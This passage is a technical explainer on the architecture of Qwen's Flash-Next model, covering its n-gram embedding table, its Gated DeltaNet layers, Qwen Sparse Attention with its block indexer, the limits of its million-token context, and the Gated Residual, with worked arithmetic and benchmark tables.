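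Google brought back large lookup tables in 2025 with the per-layer embeddings in Gemma 3n, its family of small models for phones and laptops. These tables use a single token as the key and supply extra vectors to the network's layers. A device can keep them outside the accelerator's memory. The Qwen report credits Google DeepMind with this way of adding parameters and describes n-gram embeddings as a generalisation of it, since the key becomes the local context instead of one token.

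Engram followed in January 2026. Qwen adopted its gate, which checks retrieved rows against the context. Cheng and colleagues had already adapted Engram to a residual stream with four branches that share one table but have separate gates, and Flash-Next uses the same arrangement. Qwen left out Engram's merging of similar tokens and used one table layer, whereas *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* describes Engram modules at layers 2 and 15 of a 36-layer model.

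The software uses names from both of the earlier designs behind this component. SGLang's developers call it PLE, after Google's per-layer embeddings, although Flash-Next has it in only one layer. vLLM's recipe for the model uses the name "engram" for the setting that controls where the table is placed.

### Is the model's size 125, 176 or 180 billion?

All three figures are correct, but they count different things. Qwen's model card gives 125 billion parameters for the main model, "plus 51B n-gram embedding and 4B MTP". MTP (multi-token prediction) is the drafting module.

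The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 176 billion parameters in the main model and the table, and lists the drafting module separately. Helix, an AI infrastructure company, includes all three parts and gets about 180 billion. The size of the files supports the larger total. Tenten's *Qwen Opens Its Qwen4 Architecture Bet Before the Model Family Arrives* (2026) gives it as 359,999,963,128 bytes, which is 180.0 billion parameters at two bytes each.

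The figure of 180 billion parameters is the most useful for estimating the size of the download, and 6 billion is the most useful for estimating the arithmetic per token. The 125 billion figure is a rough guide to what must fit in the accelerator's memory when the table is stored elsewhere.

SemiAnalysis also says the table holds more than 40% of the weights outside the drafting module, which is too high. The table holds 29% of those 176 billion weights, though it is 41% as large as the main model.

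A few pages wrongly count the table as part of the 125 billion. NVIDIA's documentation describes "125B total parameters (including a 51B N-gram embedding table)". The vLLM recipe has a similar sentence, although the summary at the top of the same page correctly lists the 51 billion as additional. The table can't be included because the experts take up 121 billion of the 125 billion, which leaves only 4 billion for everything else.

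## How does Gated DeltaNet lower the cost of long inputs?

Gated DeltaNet replaces the growing KV cache with a memory of fixed size. In a full-attention layer, the work per token and the size of the cache both grow with the length of the text. A Gated DeltaNet layer does the same amount of work for token 200,000 as for token 2,000.

A Gated DeltaNet layer can use only what its memory retains of an earlier token, and can't go back to the token itself. Flash-Next therefore uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and gives the fourth direct access to earlier tokens.

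### What happens when a token arrives?

The memory is a matrix, S, that links keys with values. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, as ordinary attention does. To read the memory, it multiplies S by the query. The result is a blend of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

In linear attention, the simplest design of this kind, the layer only adds to the memory. If two tokens have the same key, the layer adds their values together. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a large model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the example of a text in which Zhang San lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. A model with an add-only memory is likely to retrieve a mixture of the two cities when asked where Zhang San lives.

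Gated DeltaNet corrects the old entry instead. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the update in four steps:

1. Decay the whole memory: S̃ = α · S_old
2. Look up the current key and find the error: e = v − S̃ᵀk
3. Write back part of the error: S_new = S̃ + β · k eᵀ
4. Read the memory for this token's output: y = S_newᵀ q

Here q, k and v are the token's query, key and value. The decay α and the write strength β are numbers between 0 and 1.

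Suppose the memory holds the value 2 for some key, and a token arrives with the same key and the value 5. Let α be 0.9 and β be 0.5. The decay lowers the stored value from 2 to 1.8. The error is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, and the layer adds half of it, 1.6, so the memory now holds 3.4. With β at 1 it would hold exactly 5. (A real value is a list of 128 numbers, and the layer does the same arithmetic on each. It also rescales every key to length 1, which the example assumes.)

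The difference from the older designs grows if the same token keeps arriving:

| Design | Start | After one write | After two | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (add only) | 2 | 7 | 12 | grows without limit |
| Mamba2 (decay, then add) | 2 | 6.8 | 11.12 | 50 |
| DeltaNet (correct the error, no decay) | 2 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet (decay, then correct) | 2 | 3.4 | 4.03 | 4.55 |

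DeltaNet does best in this example because it ends on exactly the right value. However, *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), the paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet, points out that DeltaNet can only change the entry for the current key. This leaves it no quick way to clear out the old subject when a text switches to a new one. Mamba2, by contrast, can't forget one entry without fading all of them. Gated DeltaNet can wipe the memory by setting α near 0, or edit one entry and leave the rest almost untouched by setting α near 1.

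Yang and colleagues compared the three designs in 1.3-billion-parameter models without full-attention layers. When they hid a number in a text of about 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet retrieved it 92.2% of the time, Mamba2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%. DeltaNet did better on an easier test, finding a passkey in 8,000 tokens 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.8% for Gated DeltaNet.

The model computes new values of α and β for every token in each head. Each layer has 48 heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism with separate memories. The example's α of 0.9 would be very fast decay in practice, because it halves an entry in about seven tokens. At 0.999, halving takes about 700 tokens, so a head that carries information across a long document has to keep α extremely close to 1 most of the time.

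Qwen changed one part of the original layer, the gate that scales its output. Qwen computes the gate with a sigmoid function, while Yang and colleagues used a function with no upper limit. Qwen found that the sigmoid consistently improved results. Other teams have changed the update. In the formula above, β sets both how much of the old value the layer erases and how much of the new value it writes. NVIDIA's *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) sets the two amounts separately.

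Updating the memory one token at a time would make training slow, because accelerators are fastest when they process many tokens together. Yang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the text into chunks. The accelerator processes all the tokens in a chunk with a few large matrix multiplications and passes only the memory on to the next chunk. Qwen's own code for this, FlashQLA, computes a layer's output two to three times as fast as the open-source code Qwen compared it with.

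### Why does every fourth layer keep access to the text?

A fixed-size memory can keep only a limited number of entries separate. Two entries are fully separate only if their keys are at right angles, and a key with 128 numbers allows at most 128 such directions. Beyond that, entries start to mix. If two keys are 60 degrees apart, for instance, reading one also returns half of the other's value. Correction and decay reduce this mixing, but 128 directions still can't hold the contents of a 200,000-token codebase.

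Tests by Yang and colleagues show this limit. Gated DeltaNet's score for recalling a hidden number fell from 92.2% to 29.6% when the text doubled from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. When the hidden item was a UUID, a long random identifier, it scored only 27.6% at 4,000 tokens. It still beat Mamba2 and DeltaNet on both tests, but that recall is too low for a coding assistant, which has to remember the identifiers it reads.

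Attention doesn't have this problem, because it keeps every token's key and value separately. To test how many attention layers a model needs, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models that combined attention with six kinds of linear layer in different proportions. General language scores hardly changed with the proportion, but recall nearly doubled when the number of linear layers per attention layer fell from 24 to three. At three to one, most of the designs came close to or beat a model with attention in every layer. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six linear layers per attention layer, with Gated DeltaNet as one of their two preferred kinds.

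The largest models tested had 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about a model of Flash-Next's size reading 262,144 tokens. But much larger models use almost the same proportion. Qwen has used three linear layers for each attention layer since Qwen3-Next, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 linear layers and 24 attention layers.

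Qwen Sparse Attention, which Flash-Next uses in every fourth layer, preserves this access. It can select any earlier part of the text and read the original keys and values.

### How much memory does the mix save?

The size of the KV cache follows from the dimensions in the model card. Each sparse-attention layer has two key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 256 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that makes

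2 heads × 2 (key and value) × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 2,048 bytes, or 2 KiB

per token in each layer. Twelve layers need 24 KiB per token, which comes to 6 GiB at the full native window. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a GiB is about 1.07 billion.)

| KV cache | Per token | At 262,144 tokens | At 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Next, 12 layers with a cache | 24 KiB | 6 GiB | 23 GiB |
| The same model with a cache in all 48 layers | 96 KiB | 24 GiB | 92 GiB |
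| Qwen3.8-27B, 16 layers with a cache | 64 KiB | 16 GiB | 61 GiB |

A user calculated from the configuration file on Qwen's Hugging Face page that Flash-Next needs 24.75 KiB of memory per token. Of that, 0.75 KiB is for the indexer, the small network that chooses which blocks to read.

The entire fourfold reduction in cache size comes from the 36 layers that have no cache. The sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache because, as LMSYS explains, it has to keep every key and value in case a later token needs them.

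Those 36 layers still need space for their own memories. Each of the 48 heads in a layer has a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, for a total of 28.3 million numbers across the model, or 54 MiB at two bytes each. The KV cache takes up the same space at 2,304 tokens. The mix uses less memory than a KV cache in all 48 layers beyond about 770 tokens, and at 262,144 tokens the 54 MiB is less than 1% of the size of the mix's KV cache.

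According to the formulas of Wang and colleagues, a Gated DeltaNet layer with heads of this size also does less arithmetic per token than full attention once the text is longer than about 512 tokens. For the last token of a 262,144-token text, full attention needs about 512 times as much. These figures cover only the step that mixes information between tokens. Both kinds of layer also compute queries, keys and values, which takes the same amount of work per token whatever the length of the text.

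The fixed-size memory makes it harder to reuse work across requests. Many requests to a server begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. The server can process that text once and reuse its KV cache, because new tokens only add to the cache. A Gated DeltaNet layer updates its memory in place with every token, so the earlier state is lost unless the server saves a copy. For Kimi K3, whose linear layers work in much the same way, SGLang saves read-only snapshots of the memory and gives each new request its own copy to modify. Each snapshot takes up space, and a request can resume only from a point where the server saved one.

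### Does the mix make the model worse?

Gated DeltaNet made the model better in Qwen's experiments. Qwen trained three versions of a 28-layer model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The first used full attention in every layer. The second used sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 128 tokens, in three layers out of four. The third used Gated DeltaNet in those same layers. Qwen trained each version on 400 billion tokens with a context of 4,000 tokens, then on 80 billion with a context of 32,000.

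| Benchmark | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
| MATH | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| Average of all nine | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored best on seven of the nine benchmarks. Qwen cautions that the results "do not by themselves isolate which architectural component causes each improvement". A Gated DeltaNet layer also contains an output gate and a short convolution that mixes each token with its immediate neighbours. Either component could account for part of the gain.

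The Gated DeltaNet hybrid won one coding test by more than five points and came last in the other, so any single row is weak evidence. The average is more convincing, although it rests on one model of each kind. The benchmarks mostly use short questions, so they show that the Gated DeltaNet layers did not harm general ability but barely test recall over long texts.

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot reached a similar result with a version of Gated DeltaNet that gives each dimension of the key its own decay. When both models were trained with the same recipe, their 48-billion-parameter hybrid beat a full-attention model on every task they evaluated, including tasks with long inputs.

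Sliding-window layers are the obvious alternative to Gated DeltaNet, since they also need only a fixed amount of memory. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) compared the two kinds of hybrid in models of up to a billion parameters. The sliding-window hybrids did better on texts longer than any they had trained on, but the Gated DeltaNet hybrids did better after further training on long texts. These results favour Qwen's choice, because Qwen trained Flash-Next on sequences of 256,000 tokens, but they are less reassuring for users who extend the window to a million.

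### Why did Qwen keep position encoding?

Attention on its own doesn't account for word order, because it compares a query with a key in the same way whether they are two tokens apart or 20,000. Most models fix this with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between them also depends on the distance between them. Flash-Next applies RoPE to 64 of the 256 numbers in each attention head's query and key vectors.

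A hybrid model may not need position encoding in its attention layers. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) explain why in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. A sliding-window layer with a window of 64 tokens blends 64 values for each token, and neighbouring tokens share 63 of them. Their outputs are therefore more alike than those of distant tokens, and a later attention layer can use this similarity to estimate distance. Dawes and colleagues found the same effect with Moonshot's linear layers. In the small models that Liu and colleagues trained, removing position encoding from the attention layers even improved results on long texts.

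Qwen also tested a version without position encoding (RoPE). The two versions were almost indistinguishable during pre-training, but after post-training the one without RoPE was substantially more likely to never stop writing, so Qwen kept RoPE. The team doesn't report the failure rates or explain the cause. The problem may not have shown up earlier because tests of base models mostly call for short answers, whereas a post-trained model may reason for tens of thousands of tokens before it has to stop.

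Liu and colleagues did not study post-training, so their results don't contradict Qwen's. Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with Qwen's results, because it has no position encoding in any layer and Moonshot released it as a finished product. The finer-grained decay in Kimi K3's linear layers may give a stronger signal of distance, or Moonshot's post-training may avoid the problem.

RoPE may not have fully fixed the problem. The model card, which Unsloth reproduces, still suggests reducing "endless repetition" by raising the presence penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing tokens. The card also warns that a high value can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

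## How does Qwen Sparse Attention choose what to read, and does it hold up at one million tokens?

For each token, a Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) layer reads at most 2,051 tokens of the text so far, whether that text has ten thousand tokens or a million. A small scoring network called the indexer selects them. In Qwen's tests, the model found information in very long texts about as well as or better than a version with full attention, and its attention layers ran several times faster. But on a harder retrieval test, both versions did badly beyond the native window of 262,144 tokens.

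### How does the indexer pick its blocks?

The indexer has its own queries and keys, smaller than the ones used for attention. It computes a key of 128 numbers for every token. After every four tokens, it averages their keys into one block key, rescales the result to a standard size, and rotates it to mark the block's position. The rotation comes last because each token's position has a different angle, and averaging keys already rotated by different angles would blur their content.

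The indexer then compares four query vectors from the current token with the key of every completed block. LMSYS gives the score of block b as

score(b) = (1/√128) · [ReLU(q₁ · k_b) + ReLU(q₂ · k_b) + ReLU(q₃ · k_b) + ReLU(q₄ · k_b)]

Here q₁ to q₄ are the queries, k_b is the block key, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because of ReLU, a block that matches one query well keeps a high score even if it matches the other three badly. For example, if the four products are 40, −10, −20 and −5, their sum is 5 without ReLU and 40 with it. Dividing by √128 reduces the 40 to a score of about 3.5. Dividing every score by √128 doesn't change their order.

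The layer selects all 2,048 tokens in the 512 highest-scoring blocks, plus every token in the current unfinished block, which has at most three. It then runs ordinary attention over this selection, using the original keys and values. It uses the averaged keys only to find the tokens. All of the layer's attention heads share one selection, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

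A text of up to 2,048 tokens has at most 512 blocks, so the layer reads all of them. QSA and full attention differ only on longer texts.

A text that fills the native window has 262,144 tokens, divided into 65,536 blocks. For the last token, each QSA layer scores every block's key but reads less than 1% of the text. The savings follow from the layer's 24 query heads and two key-value heads, each with vectors of 256 numbers.

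| For the last of 262,144 tokens, in one layer | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| Keys compared | 262,144 token keys | 65,536 block keys, then at most 2,051 token keys |
| Multiplications | 3.2 billion | 59 million |
| Data read from memory | 512 MiB | 20 MiB |

Scoring the blocks takes 34 million of QSA's 59 million multiplications and 16 of its 20 MiB. Its share of the work grows with the length of the text, because longer texts have more blocks while the number of tokens read stays the same. At a million tokens, scoring takes more than 80% of the multiplications.

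### Why score blocks instead of tokens?

QSA builds on DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2025. DSA also reads 2,048 tokens and uses nearly the same scoring formula, with an added weight for each query head. But its indexer scores every token separately.

This lets DSA select more precisely. Sebastian Raschka's *Qwen Sparse Attention* explains that to select one token, QSA must also take the other three in its block. If each block contains only one useful token, QSA can reach 512 useful tokens and DSA can reach 2,048.

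The disadvantage of DSA is the time it spends scoring keys. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that at 128,000 tokens, the DSA indexer took 54.2% of the accelerator's time during prefill, the stage in which a model processes the input before it starts writing. QSA has a quarter as many keys to score, but doubling the length of the input still quadruples the scoring work in prefill, so the same problem returns at longer inputs.

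*AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) reports that scoring and selection took 53% of the time in a million-token prefill on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also scores one entry for every four tokens. That was 2.4 times as long as the sparse attention itself took. The share in Flash-Next may well be different, since only a quarter of its layers have an indexer, but scoring and selection are likely to become a bottleneck there too as contexts get longer.

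Another way to save work is to run the indexer in one layer and reuse its selection in the next. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model that does this with pairs of layers. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also shares selections between layers. The method relies on neighbouring layers needing similar tokens. In Flash-Next, three Gated DeltaNet layers separate each attention layer from the next, so Qwen expected less overlap in the tokens they need.

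Qwen compared the two methods in models with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding hidden items, tracing variables and counting words in long texts. With blocks of four tokens, the model matched full attention's score while cutting the estimated indexer time to a quarter. Sharing each selection between two attention layers only halved the indexer time, and the model still scored below full attention.

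Qwen also varied the number of query heads in the indexer. A few were enough to match full attention, and it settled on four.

### What can an average hide?

Averaging can hide an important token among unimportant neighbours. If one key in a block of four matches the query perfectly, and the other three have the same length but are at right angles to it and to one another, the rescaled block key matches the query only half as well as the important key does alone. With r such tokens in a block, the match falls to 1/√r of its original strength, which is a quarter for 16 tokens and an eighth for 64. Qwen limits this loss by using small blocks.

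Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Lost in a Few Heads*, showed how serious the problem can be in another model, MiniCPM4.1-8B, which selects blocks using averages of its ordinary attention keys. When the model had to find one item among many look-alikes in a text of 64,000 tokens, it succeeded 54.1% of the time with sparse attention and 97.1% with full attention.

They then ranked the blocks by the attention each would really receive, without letting the model read more of them. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, which showed that the model had been reading enough blocks, but the wrong ones. Three attention heads caused most of the drop in accuracy, and using full attention in those heads also raised accuracy to 97.5%.

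Zhang and Chen found no such loss in two models that select individual tokens. They did not test QSA, which falls between the two designs. QSA averages keys, but only four at a time, and Qwen trained those keys specifically for finding blocks.

Errors of this kind can also grow with the length of the text. Park and Hwu tested HiSA, a method that speeds up DSA by using averaged keys to discard most blocks before scoring individual tokens. On GLM-5.3, it recovered 83.9% of the tokens that the full indexer would have chosen at 16,000 tokens, but only 41.8% at 256,000. HiSA kept the same number of candidates at every length, so important blocks had to outscore more blocks in longer texts. QSA also keeps 512 blocks at every length, so it is worth testing on very long inputs.

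### How did Qwen train the indexer?

Qwen first trained the model with full attention, then added QSA in two stages late in pre-training, using sequences of 256,000 tokens.

In the first stage, Qwen trained the indexer to imitate full attention while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For each token, Qwen added up the attention that all heads gave to every earlier token and scaled the totals to sum to one. It then used the highest value in each block of four tokens as the target for that block. If the four tokens receive 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 of the attention, the target is based on 0.30, whereas an average would give 0.085. The indexer therefore learns to give a block a high score for a single important token, which partly makes up for the averaging of its keys. Training minimised the difference between these targets and the indexer's scores, measured by KL divergence, which compares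 two probability distributions.

This stage took 1,000 steps of eight sequences each, or about 2 billion tokens. The indexer was not yet good enough to use. When Qwen switched its smaller test models to sparse attention at this point, their RULER scores clearly dropped.

In the second stage, the model read only the selected blocks, and Qwen trained the whole model together so that the other layers could adapt to seeing less of the text. The indexer kept learning from the attention pattern, but only within the blocks it had selected. This stage took 8,000 steps of 96 sequences each, about 200 billion tokens. By the end, the model's loss differed from a full-attention version's by only about 0.0001. In the smaller models, joint training brought RULER scores back to the full-attention level.

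The long second stage is one reason QSA can work with so few tokens. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui, 2026) added sparse attention to finished Qwen3.5 models without further training. In its main experiments, each token could read a sixteenth of the text. For a text of a million tokens, that would be about 65,000 tokens, roughly 32 times as many as QSA reads.

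### Does the model get worse?

Qwen found no general loss of quality from QSA. On eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and code, the version with QSA averaged 76.8, compared with 75.9 for full attention. It scored higher on seven and 0.7 points lower on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. These benchmarks are a weak test of the indexer, because QSA reads the whole text when it is 2,048 tokens or shorter, and many benchmark questions are that short.

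The long-context tests are more informative. Besides RULER, Qwen used OpenAI's MRCR. In this test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the third poem about a given animal. The eight-needle version has eight such requests, so the model has to find them all and tell them apart.

| Test and text length | Full attention | QSA |
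|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128K | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| RULER, 128K–256K | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| RULER, 256K–512K | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| RULER, 512K–1M | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| Eight-needle MRCR, 128K | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| Eight-needle MRCR, 256K | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| Eight-needle MRCR, 512K | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| Eight-needle MRCR, 1M | 20.7 | 26.4 |

Up to 256,000 tokens, QSA scores about a point lower than full attention on MRCR and only slightly lower on RULER. Beyond that, it scores higher on both. This may be because full attention spreads some of its weight over hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens, while QSA leaves nearly all of them out, but Qwen did not test this explanation.

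The much larger effect is the collapse in MRCR scores between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. QSA can't be the main cause, because the full-attention version's score fell even further.

### What does a million-token window mean?

Flash-Next's native window is 262,144 tokens, the length of the sequences in its final stage of pre-training. On longer texts, the model encounters positions it did not see in that training. RoPE rotates some pairs of numbers in the queries and keys quickly, which helps distinguish neighbouring tokens. It rotates others so slowly that they don't complete a full turn within the training length. At position 800,000, these slow pairs would reach angles that are new to the model.

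YaRN, the method Qwen recommends for longer texts, slows down the slow pairs and leaves the fastest ones almost unchanged. With a factor of four, a slow pair at position 800,000 has the angle it would normally have at position 200,000. This keeps the angles within the familiar range up to 1,048,576 tokens, but it also shrinks the differences between them, so the model has less information about how far apart two distant passages are.

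Qwen's warning about short texts follows from this. Programs that run language models usually apply one fixed YaRN factor to every request. If someone sets it to four for an occasional huge document, it also squeezes the distances in a 500-token question, which the model would have handled better with the normal settings. Users who rarely exceed 262,144 tokens are therefore better off without YaRN.

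YaRN affects only the twelve attention layers and their indexers, because the Gated DeltaNet layers don't use the position encoding that YaRN modifies. The Gated DeltaNet layers can process text of any length, but Qwen did not train them on million-token texts either.

The model can thus accept a million tokens without using them well. It can still find a distinctive fact in most very long texts (93.0 on RULER), but it usually fails when it has to pick one of several similar passages (26.4 on MRCR). Real work often involves similar passages, such as several versions of a function in a codebase or the same clause with different dates in a folder of contracts. For such jobs, it is probably safer to select the relevant files first and stay within the native window.

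The drop does not have to be this steep. Kobayashi and colleagues ran eight-needle MRCR on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an older and much smaller model with full attention in every fourth layer and the same native window. With YaRN for lengths beyond that window, it scored 84.6 at 128,000 tokens, 65.5 at 256,000 and 56.4 at 512,000. Flash-Next did far better at the two shorter lengths and worse at the longest. The comparison is rough because the two teams ran the test separately and Kobayashi's team let the model reason before answering. Still, it suggests that Flash-Next's problem is handling lengths beyond those it was trained on, and that Qwen may be able to reduce this problem in later models.

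### How much faster is the attention?

In Qwen's tests at one million tokens, QSA was 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decoding, the stage in which the model writes its answer. These figures include the time the indexer takes. Qwen reports a speedup from 64,000 tokens upward, and it grew with length.

QSA saves far more arithmetic than time. At a million tokens, it needs about one-eightieth of the multiplications of full attention, by the same calculation as in the table for 262,144 tokens. But that calculation leaves out some slow steps. The accelerator has to find the 512 highest of 250,000 scores, then collect tokens from scattered places in memory, while full attention reads everything in order. Park and Hwu found that on GLM-5.3, picking the highest scores took nearly twice as long as the sparse attention that followed.

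Both of Qwen's figures are for the attention module alone. A summary on NVIDIA's developer site presents them as speedups for million-token workloads, which could suggest that the whole model runs 7.6 times as fast. QSA does not speed up the model's experts or its 36 Gated DeltaNet layers. If attention originally took 80% of the prefill time, making it 7.6 times as fast would make the whole prefill about 3.3 times as fast. If it took half, the whole prefill would be 1.8 times as fast.

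### Can the model reuse a selection?

Flash-Next also uses QSA in its multi-token prediction (MTP) module, which drafts several tokens for the main model to check. Drafting is only worthwhile if it takes much less compute than running the main model, but in a long text the module would have to score every block again for each token it drafts.

Qwen avoids this by reusing one selection for the whole draft, an idea it took from the GLM models. In the SGLang version, according to LMSYS, the module runs its indexer once, on the tokens the main model has just accepted. It then keeps that selection and adds only the newly drafted tokens. Drafting four tokens therefore takes one indexer run instead of four. The selection should remain suitable because the text grows by only a few tokens during the draft.

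To check whether the drafts became less accurate, Qwen counted how many tokens the main model accepted at a time. With four drafting steps, the average over five benchmarks was 4.07 tokens with QSA and reuse, and 4.06 with full attention. But the benchmarks cover chat, school mathematics and short programming tasks, and many of their texts probably fit within the 2,048 tokens that QSA reads in full. The result is therefore weak evidence about reuse in texts of 200,000 tokens, where it would save the most. LMSYS also reports no change in the number of accepted tokens, but gives no figures by text length.

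### What have other researchers found?

*LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) tests how well QSA chooses when it may read far fewer tokens than usual. The paper compares QSA's selection method with two replacements that need no training, limiting each to between 64 and 512 tokens. LOCKS stores a compact summary of how the keys in each block vary, and Quest, an older method, stores the highest and lowest value of each number in the keys. The model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, once with each method and limit.

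| Correct on AIME 2026 | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSA | 66.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| LOCKS | 53.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Quest | 20.0% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the small differences between QSA and LOCKS could easily be chance. Quest's poor results at 64 and 128 tokens are too large to dismiss as chance. On 50 questions from MATH-500, an easier test, QSA got between 94% and 100% right at every limit.

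The model solved 20 of the 30 competition problems even when each attention layer could read only about 64 tokens at a time. The Gated DeltaNet layers probably did much of the reasoning, since they still processed every token. The experiment shows that QSA normally selects more tokens than it needs for mathematics. But the problems are short, and Hwang limited the selection only while the model was writing, so the experiment doesn't test whether QSA can find a clause in a long contract.

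*GateSight* (Li, Lou and Li, 2026) tests a different change to Flash-Next. QSA normally keeps every token in the cache, but GateSight permanently deletes some of them after the model has read a document and before it sees any questions about it. The method uses signals from the Gated DeltaNet layers to predict which tokens the attention layers will need. The paper compares it with KVzip, which makes the model reconstruct the document from its cache and keeps the tokens that were useful for this.

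They tested both methods on SCBench, a set of twelve tasks with several questions about each document, using documents of up to 262,000 tokens.

| Share of the cache kept | GateSight | KVzip |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| 40% | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| 10% | 38.4 | 23.0 |

Results differed sharply between tasks. On seven of the twelve, GateSight kept 98% of the model's original accuracy with a tenth of the cache. But it did much worse than KVzip on tasks that required copying text exactly, such as looking up the random value for a given key. On one of these, it trailed by 88.6 points with 40% of the cache. Exact copying depends on particular tokens, and it is hard to predict which ones before seeing the question. This supports Qwen's decision to keep every key and value and let the indexer choose which ones to read.

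Li and colleagues also ran RULER on texts of 4,096 tokens, where GateSight's average score fell from 93.4 with 70% of the cache kept to 70.0 with 40% kept. At 40%, only about 1,600 tokens remain, few enough for QSA to read them all, so the errors must have come from the deletions and not from the indexer's choices.

Deleting tokens also shortens the list of block keys, which QSA alone does not do. If a tenth of a 262,144-token text remains, the indexer has to score about 6,500 blocks for each new token instead of 65,536. GateSight's own calculations took only 0.175 seconds for a 256,000-token document that took the model 14.2 seconds to read on two NVIDIA H200 accelerators. KVzip took 55.4 seconds.

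Other researchers have reduced the indexer's work without deleting anything, although so far on models with DeepSeek's design. Qi and colleagues scan the text once for each group of neighbouring tokens, then select from the resulting candidates separately for each token. At 256,000 tokens, this made attention during prefill up to 6.22 times as fast as standard DSA, with almost no loss of accuracy. Park and Hwu group keys by similarity instead of position, so the indexer can skip whole groups that don't match. At a million tokens, their method processed the input 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as scoring every key. One of their two test models was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already compresses its keys four to one, so a similar method might also speed up QSA.

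## What does the Gated Residual change?

The Gated Residual (GR) gives each layer more control over which earlier results it uses. An ordinary residual stream is one running total, in which every earlier layer's output has the same weight. GR keeps four running totals, called branches, and each layer blends them in its own way for each token. In Qwen's tests, models with GR did clearly better than models with an ordinary stream, but only about as well as models with mHC, a similar design from DeepSeek. Qwen therefore argues for GR over mHC mostly on the grounds of efficiency and stability.

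### Why is a single stream a weakness?

The two parts of each layer, called sublayers, add their outputs to the stream separately, so Flash-Next's 48 layers make 96 additions.

In the standard design, each sublayer rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it. This keeps training stable, but the more outputs the stream contains, the smaller each one becomes after rescaling. Suppose all the vectors in the sum have the same length and point in unrelated directions. The fourth sublayer reads a sum of four vectors (the token's original vector and three outputs), each half as long as the total. By the 96th sublayer, the sum contains 96 vectors, each about a tenth as long as the total.

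An early result therefore fades as later layers add theirs. Late layers have a related problem because each new output is smaller relative to what the stream already holds, as *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out.

### What had others tried?

Qwen started from Alternating Updates, a 2023 method that replaces the single stream with several branches. In Qwen's simplified version, each sublayer reads a weighted sum of the branches, using one learned number per branch, and writes its output to only one of them. Successive sublayers write to the branches in turn, so with four branches, each branch receives every fourth output. This takes almost no extra arithmetic but lowered the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model by about 0.01, so some of the benefit comes from having more than one branch.

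Hyper-Connections, introduced in 2024, are more flexible. Each sublayer has learned weights for reading from every branch and for writing to every branch, plus a matrix M that mixes the branches with one another:

new branches = M · old branches + write weights × output

The mixing is risky because every sublayer multiplies the branches by another matrix, so small amplifications compound. If each matrix enlarged the signal by 10%, 84 in a row would enlarge it about 3,000 times. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) reports a peak amplification of about that size in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose loss suddenly rose around training step 12,000.

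Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek solved this by allowing no negative numbers in M and making every row and column add up to 1. Each new branch is then a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. The product of such matrices follows the same rule, so the signal stays bounded however deep the network is. In practice, the peak fell to about 1.6 rather than 1, because the algorithm that enforces the rule stops after 20 rounds and is slightly inexact. Training took 6.7% longer than with an ordinary stream. mHC stands for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their use in DeepSeek's V4 models.

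### How does GR read and write?

GR has a read step before each sublayer and a write step after it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the equations, which amount to the following:

1. Normalise each branch: R̂ᵢ = RMSNorm(Rᵢ)
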